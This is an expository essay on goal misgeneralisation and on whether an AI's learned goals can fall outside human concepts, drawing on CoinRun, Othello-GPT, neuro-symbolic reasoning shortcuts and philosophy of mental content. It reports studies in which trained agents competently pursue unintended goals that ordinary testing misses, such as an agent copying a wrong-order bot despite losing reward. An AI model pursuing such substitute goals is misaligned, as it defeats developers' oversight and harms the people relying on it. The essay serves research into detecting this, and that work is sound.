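# Learned goals that human concepts do not fit

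## What a learned goal is and why someone has to name it

A learned goal is whatever a trained machine-learning system steers towards. It can differ from what the training rewarded, and nobody can find it by reading the training code. To identify it, people propose a description, called a goal hypothesis, such as "it is trying to reach the coin". They then work out how the system would behave if the hypothesis were right, and watch what it does. Somebody has to think of the hypothesis first, and the ideas people draw on grew out of human senses and purposes. A network's internal categories developed differently, so its goal might depend on a distinction that no person has ever drawn, in which case no hypothesis that anyone proposes would name it.

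### Why a good score leaves the goal open

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine which output (a move in a game, say) it produces for each input (the pixels of the game screen). Training repeats three steps: the network produces an output, a scoring rule written by the developers grades it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have raised the grade. The scoring rule is called the training objective. In reinforcement learning, the grade is a reward that the system, or "agent", collects by acting in an environment. The training distribution is the range of situations the system encounters during training and how often each occurs.

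Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe what can go wrong using two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both do well on the training data but behave differently outside it. Because the score doesn't distinguish them, which one training arrives at depends on inductive biases and luck. Inductive biases are features of the network's design and the training algorithm that make some solutions more likely than others. Luck includes the parameters' random starting values.

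*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version. A policy is a rule for acting. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and some other objective $\tilde U$ if, for every distribution of situations used in training, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Suppose also that somewhere outside training, the best policies for $\tilde U$ do very badly on $U$. Then a training method that can output any agent fully capable in training can output one that pursues $\tilde U$ as soon as conditions change. The lemma follows almost directly from the definitions and depends mostly on the assumption that the method can output any such agent. Real training methods have inductive biases that favor some candidates over others. So the lemma shows that a wrong goal is possible under ambiguity, but not how likely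 it is.

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The system stays competent in a new setting but uses that competence to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, with an expert bot nearby that it could copy. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past rewards. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a lesser problem because an agent that does nothing scores around zero.

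### CoinRun

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a small platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran, quite skilfully, to the end of the level.

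Both of the obvious goal hypotheses have plain English names here: "get the coin" and "go right". They prescribe the same behaviour in training, but different behaviour once the coin is moved. The agents trained on 100,000 different generated levels, but this variety did not help because the coin's position never varied. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. This is encouraging, but the fix required someone who already suspected that the coin's position was the problem.

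The wall at the end of the level was a third candidate for the agent's goal, since the coin in training had also always lain beside it. An agent of this type has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates rose at the end of a level, and across 950 images it made no discernible difference whether a coin was visible. To test whether the wall was the goal, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there, or turn back after overshooting, while one whose goal was to go right should keep going. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, yet the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor and critic had learned different stand-ins for the reward, so identifying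 the agent's learned goal takes some care. The actor determines what the agent steers towards, and on this evidence its goal is to go right.

This is a process of elimination, and it works well within limits. The researcher lists the candidate goals, finds a situation in which they prescribe different behaviour, and rules out those that don't match what the agent does. The 2025 paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does the same when it tests agents on "distinguishing levels", where the intended goal and the suspected substitute call for different behaviour. It also checks that a low score on these levels comes from pursuit of the substitute rather than from incompetence.

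But elimination can only rule out goals that someone has already thought of. The tests favoured "go right" over "coin" and "wall". They did not rule out "get as far as possible from where you started", which would produce the same run through the same permeable wall, because the agent always starts at the left. Langosco and colleagues grant that other objectives might explain the behaviour and say, rightly, that one plausible substitute is enough for their purpose. Another level could distinguish "go right" from this rival, but someone would have to think of the rival before building the level, just as someone had to think of "wall" as a goal before testing it with a permeable wall.

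### What goals are made of

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. It is often represented as a direction in the network's activations, which are the values its internal units take on as it processes an input. This means that a particular weighted sum of the activations is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A concept is a way of sorting cases that a person or system uses in thought or computation, whether or not a word exists for it. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or system uses to model the world.

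An agent's goals depend on its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. To have this goal, its model of the world must include paperclips or something equivalent. An agent that has no representation of coins cannot have coins as a goal, however much it was rewarded for getting them in training.

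Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show goals breaking up into features in a setting simple enough to measure. They trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, chosen from three colours and four shapes. Then they offered each agent pairs of objects, including colours and shapes absent from its training, and recorded which it reached first. Training had not fixed those choices, but they were fairly orderly. When each object was given a single score, the higher score predicted the favoured object in about 90% of pairs held back from the fitting. Objects scored higher when they shared particular features with the training goal. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and agents still favoured features of their first goal after further training on a different one.

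Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in their own maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. So we can't infer which of the line's properties the agent learned to pursue just from knowing that it was rewarded for reaching a yellow line, and we can't infer it from a general rule about shape and colour either.

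Both teams made the objects themselves, so they describe them by shape and colour and average the agent's choices by those categories. An agent might instead respond only to the amount of slanting edge in view. Its scores would then go up for both crosses and diamonds, and a table of shapes would show two partial preferences where the network has one. Brown and Young find that training on one feature can change how much an agent values another, which they model as an effect of similarity between features. An unlisted feature could produce the same pattern, though nothing in the experiment shows that one did.

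Some goals in these toy worlds are already hard to name in English. In a game called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it tried to gather them all. "Collect keys" doesn't fully describe its goal, because the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* says that a substitute goal is difficult to define for this game, and reports the average number of keys carried instead. Shah and colleagues trained another agent in short episodes full of monsters, where it learned that shields are worth having. In long episodes, it kept taking shields after the monsters were dead, even when this meant getting fewer apples, but it did so less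 than an agent that always preferred shields would have, so its goal fell somewhere on a spectrum between two goals that have names.

Human concepts can still describe these goals. "Anything that looks like a key, wherever it appears" is a good description once someone has watched the agent for a while, and a number can identify a point on a spectrum. But these examples show that the first name someone gives a learned goal is often only roughly right.

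### The best of a bad list

Philosophers have studied a version of this difficulty in detail. In inference to the best explanation, or abduction, people collect the available explanations of some evidence and believe the best one. Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that the premise is comparative (this hypothesis beats those others) but the conclusion is absolute (this hypothesis is true). To justify that step, people would need to be good at including the true explanation among those they think of. John Stuart Mill had already put the worry more strongly. In a passage quoted in the Encyclopedia's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he wrote that besides the two hypotheses that fit the facts, there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted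 to conceive".

For learned goals the gap shows up in the algebra. Langosco and colleagues give a formula for inferring an agent's objective from an observed path $\tau$:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $R$ ranges over a set of candidate reward functions, $\eta(R)$ is how likely $R$ seemed beforehand, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would take the path $\tau$. A goal outside the set starts at probability zero and stays there whatever the agent does. All the probability is divided among the candidates in the set, so one of them always ranks highest.

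As a partial safeguard, their method also compares the path with what a "device" would produce, where a device is a policy that maps what it sees to moves without optimising anything. On a small grid, this separated goal-directed paths from aimless ones almost perfectly, but every goal in that test was on the list. An agent competently pursuing an unlisted goal could fit all the candidates badly and be classified as a device, so observers would think it was broken.

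The same filter applies to the published examples. Shah and colleagues include an example only if they can attribute a goal to the system, meaning some non-trivial task on which it does nearly as well as possible. That rule is sensible for demonstrating the phenomenon, but it excludes any system with a goal nobody could state. The fact that every goal in their collection has an English name is therefore little evidence of how common goals without one might be.

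Philosophers have offered several responses to the bad lot objection. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, separates those who reformulate the rule of inference from those who think the objection itself is confused. Adding "none of the above" makes the list of explanations complete, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, that entry predicts nothing in particular, so it can hardly compete with the others. Another response is to require that the winner be good enough as well as best. This is worth doing with learned goals, where "good enough" can mean predicting behaviour in new situations, and it will catch a description that fails in the situations someone thinks to try. A more modest response is to conclude only that the winner is closer to the truth than its listed rivals, but that is little help to anyone who needs to know what the system will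 do somewhere new. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, advises people to wait until they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. A CoinRun investigator who followed that advice would have thought of the wall before settling on "right". But a goal built on a concept that nobody has is not easily available in any ordinary sense, so the advice does not seem to help anyone find it.

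The objection alone does not show that the list is incomplete. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford holds that scientists regularly miss serious rivals to the theories they accept. Ruhmkorff argues in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Stanford gives no evidence that theories accepted now probably have such rivals. Someone who suspects that a network has an unnameable goal needs to give the same sort of evidence.

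### Two claims

The true goal may be missing from the list simply because nobody has thought of it yet. People have the concept of a wall, for example, but may not have considered that the goal involves one. More thought or a colleague's suggestion will then supply the hypothesis. A harder possibility is that nobody has the concept the goal uses, because the goal depends on a way of sorting cases that no human concept matches. People could then keep combining the concepts they have and never describe the goal, or describe it only at extreme length. The same problem arises if a human concept agrees with the system's on ordinary cases but differs on unusual ones.

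The formal result about ambiguity does not answer this, because Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and the agent model the world with the same variables. They set aside ontology mismatch, where two ontologies have no simple, reliable translation between them. Under their assumption, developers can always describe the agent's goal using their own variables, even when the goal is wrong.

A network can have unfamiliar features without having a goal made of them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* mainly discusses the risk of unfamiliar features: a system that thinks in exotic physics would be hard to follow, much as a modern physicist with a bag of electronics would have baffled people in the year 500. That system might still want nothing except paperclips, and "it wants paperclips" would then be a true and complete statement of its goal, even if the calculations behind each move were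 strange. A CoinRun agent might likewise detect the coin through some texture that no person would notice and still be after the coin, provided that it keeps pursuing the coin when the two are separated. Finding unfamiliar features in a network therefore supports the claim that its goal is unfamiliar only if there is a further reason to think the goal itself is defined in terms of those features.

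## Having no concept for something, and dividing things differently

People may fail to name what a network steers towards because they lack a word for it, lack the concept, have a concept that only nearly matches, or are unable to hold the concept at all. An experimenter can tell these apart by comparing how people sort cases with how the network sorts them. This requires finding out how the network sorts any given case, which is often the hard part.

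A missing word is the mildest mismatch. English has no single word for the goal the Keys and Chests agent learned, but a short phrase describes it. An experimenter can test for this kind of mismatch by giving such a phrase to someone who has never seen the network and asking them to sort new cases. If their answers match the network's, the mismatch is only a missing word.

When people have no concept for a distinction the network makes, no short phrase describes it, but they can learn it from examples, much as trainee doctors learn to read X-rays by having a teacher correct them. The experimenter shows people cases that the network has sorted, corrects their guesses for a while, and then tests them on new cases. Some of the new cases have to be unusual, to check whether people have instead learned a similar concept that happens to fit the practice cases.

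Dividing things differently means that a human concept agrees with the network's on ordinary cases but differs on unusual ones. Testing for this requires two batches of cases, one sampled as they naturally occur and one chosen to be unusual, and the mismatch appears only in the second. Someone has to guess which unusual cases to include, and a case can be unusual in many ways.

Finally, there may be concepts that people cannot learn to use. Suppose a network sorts cases by how forty measurements interact, so that no measurement means anything without the other thirty-nine. A person could write the rule down and apply it with a calculator, but could not use it in their own thinking. If people still failed to sort the cases after long practice, while a simple computer program succeeded with the same examples, that would suggest the concept is beyond them. The test cannot be conclusive, because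 people might succeed with better teaching.

The four cases have no sharp boundaries between them, and the length of the shortest adequate description of a goal in human vocabulary is a more graded measure. But the distinction is still useful because the cases call for different remedies, and near-agreement is by far the hardest to notice.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the standard example of two concepts that agree on everything anyone has seen. Pick a future date $t$. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Writing $E$ for "someone examines it before $t$":

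$$\text{grue} \iff (E \wedge \text{green}) \vee (\neg E \wedge \text{blue})$$

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green. Every one of them was also grue, because $t$ has not arrived. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have therefore passed exactly the same tests, although they disagree about the first emerald that someone examines after $t$. More emeralds don't help. Both hypotheses give the evidence $D$ the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

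$$\frac{P(\text{all green} \mid D)}{P(\text{all grue} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{all green})}{P(\text{all grue})}$$

and whatever preference someone had for green at the start is the preference they end up with. The blog post *proving grues temporality* (2008) used an emerald discovered in 2021 as its future case. That year has come and gone and emeralds are still green, which disposes of that version of grue and leaves every version with a later date untouched.

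The natural complaint is that grue is rigged, because its definition mentions a date and the definition of green does not. But the date comes from the choice of starting words. Let "bleen" apply to things that someone examines before $t$ and that are blue, and to everything else that is green. Then

$$\text{green} \iff (E \wedge \text{grue}) \vee (\neg E \wedge \text{bleen})$$

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention $t$ to define "green", just as we have to mention it to define "grue", so each concept is simple in its own vocabulary and contrived in the other. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) sets out three attempts to say what is wrong with grue: it refers to a time, it breaks some limit on how people may define words, or it picks out an unnatural property. The symmetry is a problem for the first attempt in particular.

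The same thing happens with the CoinRun agent's goal, with the edge of the training distribution in place of the date. An observer who can talk about coins but has no notion of left and right would find the goal contrived. They would have to describe it as reaching the coin in levels built like the training levels, and reaching some place with no coin in other levels. An observer who has the word "right" can describe the goal in two words, "go right". So when a learned goal looks contrived, the observer may be using the wrong vocabulary.

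### Natural kinds as a reply

Nobody expects emeralds to turn out grue, and Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traces this to an "innate flair" for natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines a natural kind as one that corresponds to a grouping that does not depend on humans, such as a chemical element. On Quine's view, people innately notice that green things resemble one another and grue things do not. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says that natural selection presumably produced the human sense of similarity, so far as that sense fits regularities in nature well enough to make simple predictions succeed. Science later replaces it with stricter standards, under which two things are similar if one could take the other's place in the workings of the world.

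If that is right, it should give us some reassurance about networks too. Training also penalizes bad predictions, and a network that sorted emeralds by grue would start making them as soon as $t$ passed. The philosopher Khalidi describes how scientists revise their categories until they correspond to real divisions in nature, and a learning algorithm does something loosely similar.

This reassurance has limits. Selection shaped human similarity judgements for human lives, and a network inherits that history only through its data and design. The correction also works only where errors have consequences. A network whose training ends before $t$ is never penalised for learning grue instead of green, and a CoinRun agent whose coin never moves is never penalised for learning to go right instead of to the coin.

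A bigger problem is that there is more than one good way to divide up nature. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, takes Goodman to claim only that some kinds are relevant for this or that purpose, and asks whether biological classifications are natural because they capture form and function or because they capture evolutionary history. A crocodile looks like a big lizard but is more closely related to birds than to lizards. Two learners could therefore both have natural concepts and agree about most animals, but disagree about crocodiles. The appeal to natural kinds is a decent reason to expect that few networks will have concepts as contrived as grue, but a much weaker reason to expect them to share human concepts in borderline cases.

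### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

One well-documented mismatch of vocabulary comes from a language model trained on the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

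To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe can use only weighted sums of the activations, so its success suggests that the network represents the property as a direction. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did badly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the flexible probe's output matched a different board, and the predicted moves changed to suit that board. The network therefore represented the board and used it to predict moves, but apparently did not represent "black", "white" and "empty" as directions.

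The tangle came from labelling discs by colour. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed that some of the network's internal units became active on every other move. One of them responded on odd-numbered moves to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even-numbered moves to the same pair with the colours swapped. In both cases, the disc on D1 belongs to the opponent and the disc on E2 belongs to the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc makes black's legal moves legal for white, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful categories for it than "black" and "white".

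The linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc is black exactly when $m \times p = +1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ matches their product across all four combinations, so a linear probe cannot recover "black" from them. A flexible probe can multiply them, and Nanda suspects that the flexible probe had learned to do this.

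Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer with the new labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", against 75% with "black", "white" and "empty". The 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues more generally that a probe score means little until it is compared with what can be predicted from simple inputs alone. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the probe directions affect the network's output. When they pushed the activations along these directions to flip a disc, the predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors, judged against the altered board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone.

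At worst, people lacked a word for this feature. "Mine" and "yours" are among the first concepts children learn, and "a disc of the player about to move" describes the feature completely. Nanda writes that the model seemed "alien and unintuitive" until he changed perspective, but he got his main results in about 20 hours of work over a weekend. This counts against treating a failed probe as evidence of a concept humans cannot grasp.

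However, this is one feature of one toy system, and researchers could check every guess against the true state of the board. Nanda warns about generalising to language models. The board doesn't explain everything in Othello-GPT either. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. Nanda and colleagues guess that it may be using simpler features in those cases, such as whether the player's own discs surround an empty square.

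Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on odd-numbered moves was close to perfect, because black plays those moves and "black" and "mine" are then the same discs. If the researchers had looked only at black's turns, they would have reported that the network represents black discs, and they would have been wrong on every one of white's turns. The mismatch was impossible to miss because white's turns make up half the data, but it might have stayed hidden if white had moved only once in ten thousand turns.

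### Right sums from wrong digits

Researchers have studied networks that reach right answers through wrong concepts. In a neuro-symbolic model, a neural network turns an image into named concepts, such as which digits appear in it, and a fixed set of logical rules computes the answer from those concepts. Developers usually train the model on the final answers alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a reasoning shortcut as a case in which such a model gets its answers right and obeys the rules, but the meanings of its concepts don't match their names.

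*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes MNIST-Half, a small dataset of handwritten digits that makes this easy to check by hand. The dataset uses only the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The first two sums determine the numbers the network must assign to pictures of a 0 and a 1. If the network assigns $a$ to pictures of a 2, it must assign $5-a$ to pictures of a 3 and $6-a$ to pictures of a 4. All three numbers must lie between 0 and 4, so $a$ can be 2, 3 or 4.

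| Value given to a picture of 2 | Of 3 | Of 4 | Answer to 2+3 | Answer to 2+4 | Answer to 1+3 (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

All three networks score perfectly in training, but two of them have no concept of 3, which can be detected only by testing them on sums outside the training set.

Fuller data can solve this particular problem if the network processes each picture separately. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows that no shortcut remains for such a network when training includes every pair of digits, because sums like 3+3 = 6 determine each digit's value individually. If the network processes both pictures together, the formula in the same paper allows more than $10^{78}$ ways of assigning digits that get every sum right. The training data are identical in the two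 cases, so the difference comes from the network's design.

Even complete data aren't always enough. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving model with the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model that confuses the two still stops whenever it should, because the rule treats them alike, so training on every combination of the two would not reveal the mistake. If the model were reused in an ambulance, under a new rule that allows crossing red lights in an emergency, it would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to gauge how often this happens in deployed systems, but standard training produces shortcuts in many of the field's benchmarks.

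### Why near-agreement is the most dangerous

People will notice most kinds of mismatch. If they lack the word or the concept for a goal, or could never hold the concept, their best descriptions will fail on everyday cases, and they will know that they haven't understood the system. The 75% probe was a warning of this kind. But if they have a concept that divides things differently from the network's, their descriptions will work on everyday cases, and they will stop looking for a mismatch.

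Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of ordinary test situations in which the human concept and the network's give different results. The chance that $n$ independent tests all miss the difference is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in ten thousand, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand tests all miss it. In the original CoinRun levels $\varepsilon$ was zero, so every test on those levels would have missed the difference.

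The other mismatches can also turn into this one. Someone who cannot describe a goal exactly is likely to settle for the nearest familiar word. If that word fits most of the time, they stop noticing that they don't understand the goal, even though the word is wrong in the cases nobody has checked.

Everyone's concepts differ a little at the edges. Two people can disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich and still understand each other, and many mismatches between people and networks are probably just as harmless. A mismatch matters if the system will meet the disputed cases and much depends on them. There is some reason to expect an agent to meet them, because it chooses where to go. If the disputed cases are an easy way to get what it steers towards, it will head for them, as the agent in Keys and Chests headed for pictures of keys that it could never pick up.

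The best defence is to test the concept directly instead of the answers it leads to. Showing a digit network a 3 and checking which number it assigns quickly exposes the shortcut. But this works only if people already have the right concept to check against and choose the right cases to show. Strong Go programs misjudge the liberties (adjacent empty points) of stones that form a ring, and ordinary games did little to expose this error.

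## What makes a goal about one thing rather than another

Comparing a network's concept or goal with a human concept only makes sense if the network's concept or goal is about something in particular. Before anyone can say that no human concept names a goal, something has to make it a goal of reaching coins, for example, rather than of reaching the places where coins usually lie. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a mental state is about, and they have argued for decades over what determines it, often using the example of a frog.

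### Flies, food or small dark things

A frog feeds by darting out its tongue at small dark things that move past its eyes. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will leap at any object that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, and that it will starve surrounded by food if none of it moves. So the frog's goal might be to catch flies, or food, or small dark moving things.

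We can't tell by watching the frog in its pond whether it is after flies, food, or small dark moving things, because nearly every small dark thing that moves there is a fly, and flies are food. An experimenter can separate these by flicking a dark pellet past the frog, but the frog's snap at the pellet doesn't settle the question either. The frog may have been after small dark moving things and got one, or it may have been after flies and mistook the pellet for one. It would snap in both cases, and we can't call the snap a mistake unless we already know what the frog was after.

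The CoinRun agent raises the same question. It ran past the coin, which seemed to show that its goal was to go right. Someone could still insist that it wanted the coin and mistook the end of the level for the coin.

### What causes the state

The simplest theory, that an internal state is about whatever causes it, leaves no room for error. Flies cause the state that triggers a frog's tongue, but so do pellets. The theory therefore implies that the state is about flies-or-pellets, and that the frog could never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to trained networks. A network's internal state may correlate with an object, with the light reflected from it, and with other things that set the state off by mistake, and the correlations alone don't determine which of these the state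 represents.

One repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that this would keep a fox seen in fog out of the meaning of "dog". For a network, the obvious normal conditions are those of training, but the candidate goals coincide in those conditions.

The philosopher Fred Dretske's theory shows the difficulty precisely. On his definition, a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if, given suitable background conditions, $C$ is certain whenever $R$ occurs. The state represents $C$ if it has the function of indicating $C$, which it can acquire through evolution or learning. Take a state that becomes active only at the end of CoinRun's training levels:

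$$P(\text{coin nearby} \mid R) = P(\text{wall nearby} \mid R) = P(\text{far right} \mid R) = 1$$

The state indicates all three, and the probabilities don't show which one it has the function of indicating.

Dretske found a similar problem in bacteria that carry magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they survive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. They have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

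Dretske's solution requires that a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that the signs it relies on keep changing while the thing they indicate stays the same. Placing the coin at random in some CoinRun levels has a similar effect, because position stops being a reliable sign of reward. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Loewer's objection that a creature stops learning when it dies, which leaves a finite list of signs that its state might be about instead. The same objection applies to a network, because its training also ends.

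### What selection favoured

On teleological theories, what a representation is about depends on its function. A part's function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that explains why selection kept them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because that is why selection kept them. Functions can also come from learning on some of these theories, so training can take the place of natural selection.

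Fodor objected that selection cannot distinguish flies from small dark moving things if the two always occur together. The usual reply is that a trait is selected only for the properties that made a causal difference, so the heart was selected for pumping blood rather than for making a thumping sound. In CoinRun, it is easy to check which property made the difference, because the experimenters wrote the reward and gave it only for the coin.

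However, more than one property can make a causal difference. The frog caught flies by detecting small, dark, moving things, and the flies fed it. Ruth Millikan looks at what had to be true for the prey-catching system to benefit the frog, and concludes that the frog's internal state is about frog food. Karen Neander looks at what the frog's visual system responds to. It never responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On her theory, the state is about something small, dark and moving.

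Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. A mutation lets the kimu see red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at red things. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new brain state means "no snorf here", and nothing in their brains represents red. But if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would hurry over to it. Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu's brain state.

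The CoinRun agent is much like a kimu. It was selected for reaching the coin, because the coin produced the reward, so on a theory like Millikan's the agent wants the coin and makes a mistake whenever it runs past one. A system trained on the right reward could then be bad at pursuing the right goal, but it could never have the wrong one. David Papineau's theory has a similar result and applies directly to desires. On his theory, a desire is for whatever effect selection favoured it for producing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can want sex without wanting babies. These theories may describe what the training was for, but they don't help describe a learned goal that differs from that purpose.

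Neander's theory does better, because an agent insensitive to coins can't have been selected for responding to them. But it is a theory of perception, so it explains what an agent detects, not which of those things the agent pursues.

One can also question whether history should matter at all. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact duplicate of a human being. Suppose that a network's random starting values happened, by a similar coincidence, to match those of the trained CoinRun agent. That network would make the same moves as the agent in every level, despite having no history of selection. As Landau and Keren explain, the philosopher Nicholas Shea would say that the swamp duplicate has no settled content at first but can gain it by learning from feedback. But someone predicting what the two networks will do would have no reason to treat them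 differently, even at the start.

### What predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett holds that the right description of a system's beliefs and goals is the one that best predicts its behaviour, and that no deeper fact makes it right. One of his examples is a vending machine built to accept American quarters that also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size, weight and metal. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. If someone ships the machine to Panama for use there, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the same is true of human minds.

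The definition of a learned goal as what a system steers towards is closest to Dennett's view. If we describe the frog's goal as "small dark moving things", we can predict that it will snap at pellets, whereas with "flies" we also have to assume that the frog makes mistakes. "Go right" is a better description than "get the coin" for the same reason.

Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals, so adding a false belief can make almost any hypothesis about an agent's goal fit its behaviour. "It wants the coin and believes that the coin is always at the far right" predicts the same behaviour as "it wants to go right". The false belief seems to add nothing, since the agent keeps running even when a coin is in plain view. This is a good reason to prefer the simpler description, "it wants to go right", though behaviour alone doesn't prove it.

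None of these theories has won general agreement. The philosopher Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that neither the informational nor the teleological theories pick out content that is as fine-grained and definite as people usually assume it to be. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, calls Dennett's case for some indeterminacy unanswerable, but says he does not know how much there is.

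### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine argued that some questions about meaning have no answer. He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, so she translates it as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, and "gavagai" could mean one of those. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate their word for "same". If she takes it to mean "part of the same animal as", the rival translation still fits. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no fact makes one of them correct.

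Noam Chomsky defended the main reply, that Quine has shown only that the evidence does not settle which translation is correct. Evidence does not settle which theory is correct in any science, and few people infer that physics has no facts. Facts about how the speakers' minds work might also favour one translation, even if their behaviour does not. Quine answered that even all the physical facts would not settle the choice.

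This kind of indeterminacy is mostly harmless for learned goals. An agent that pursues rabbits and one that pursues attached rabbit parts will go to the same places in every situation, so either description is enough to predict what the agent will do.

### Content unlike ours

Quine's linguist has words for all the candidate meanings. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask what would happen if an AI system's states had content that people have no words for. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. A system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a factor that is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease that only needs a name, or it might cut across all existing categories,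 so that no human term or combination of terms matches it.

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that an interpreter can always find some translation, a view that followers of Quine and Davidson might hold. First, people might recognise that a system is sorting things and still have no category that sorts them the same way. Second, this method of translation works by attributing beliefs and desires, which the system may not have. The second reason matters less for goals in the sense used here, because observers can see what a system steers towards without deciding whether it has desires.

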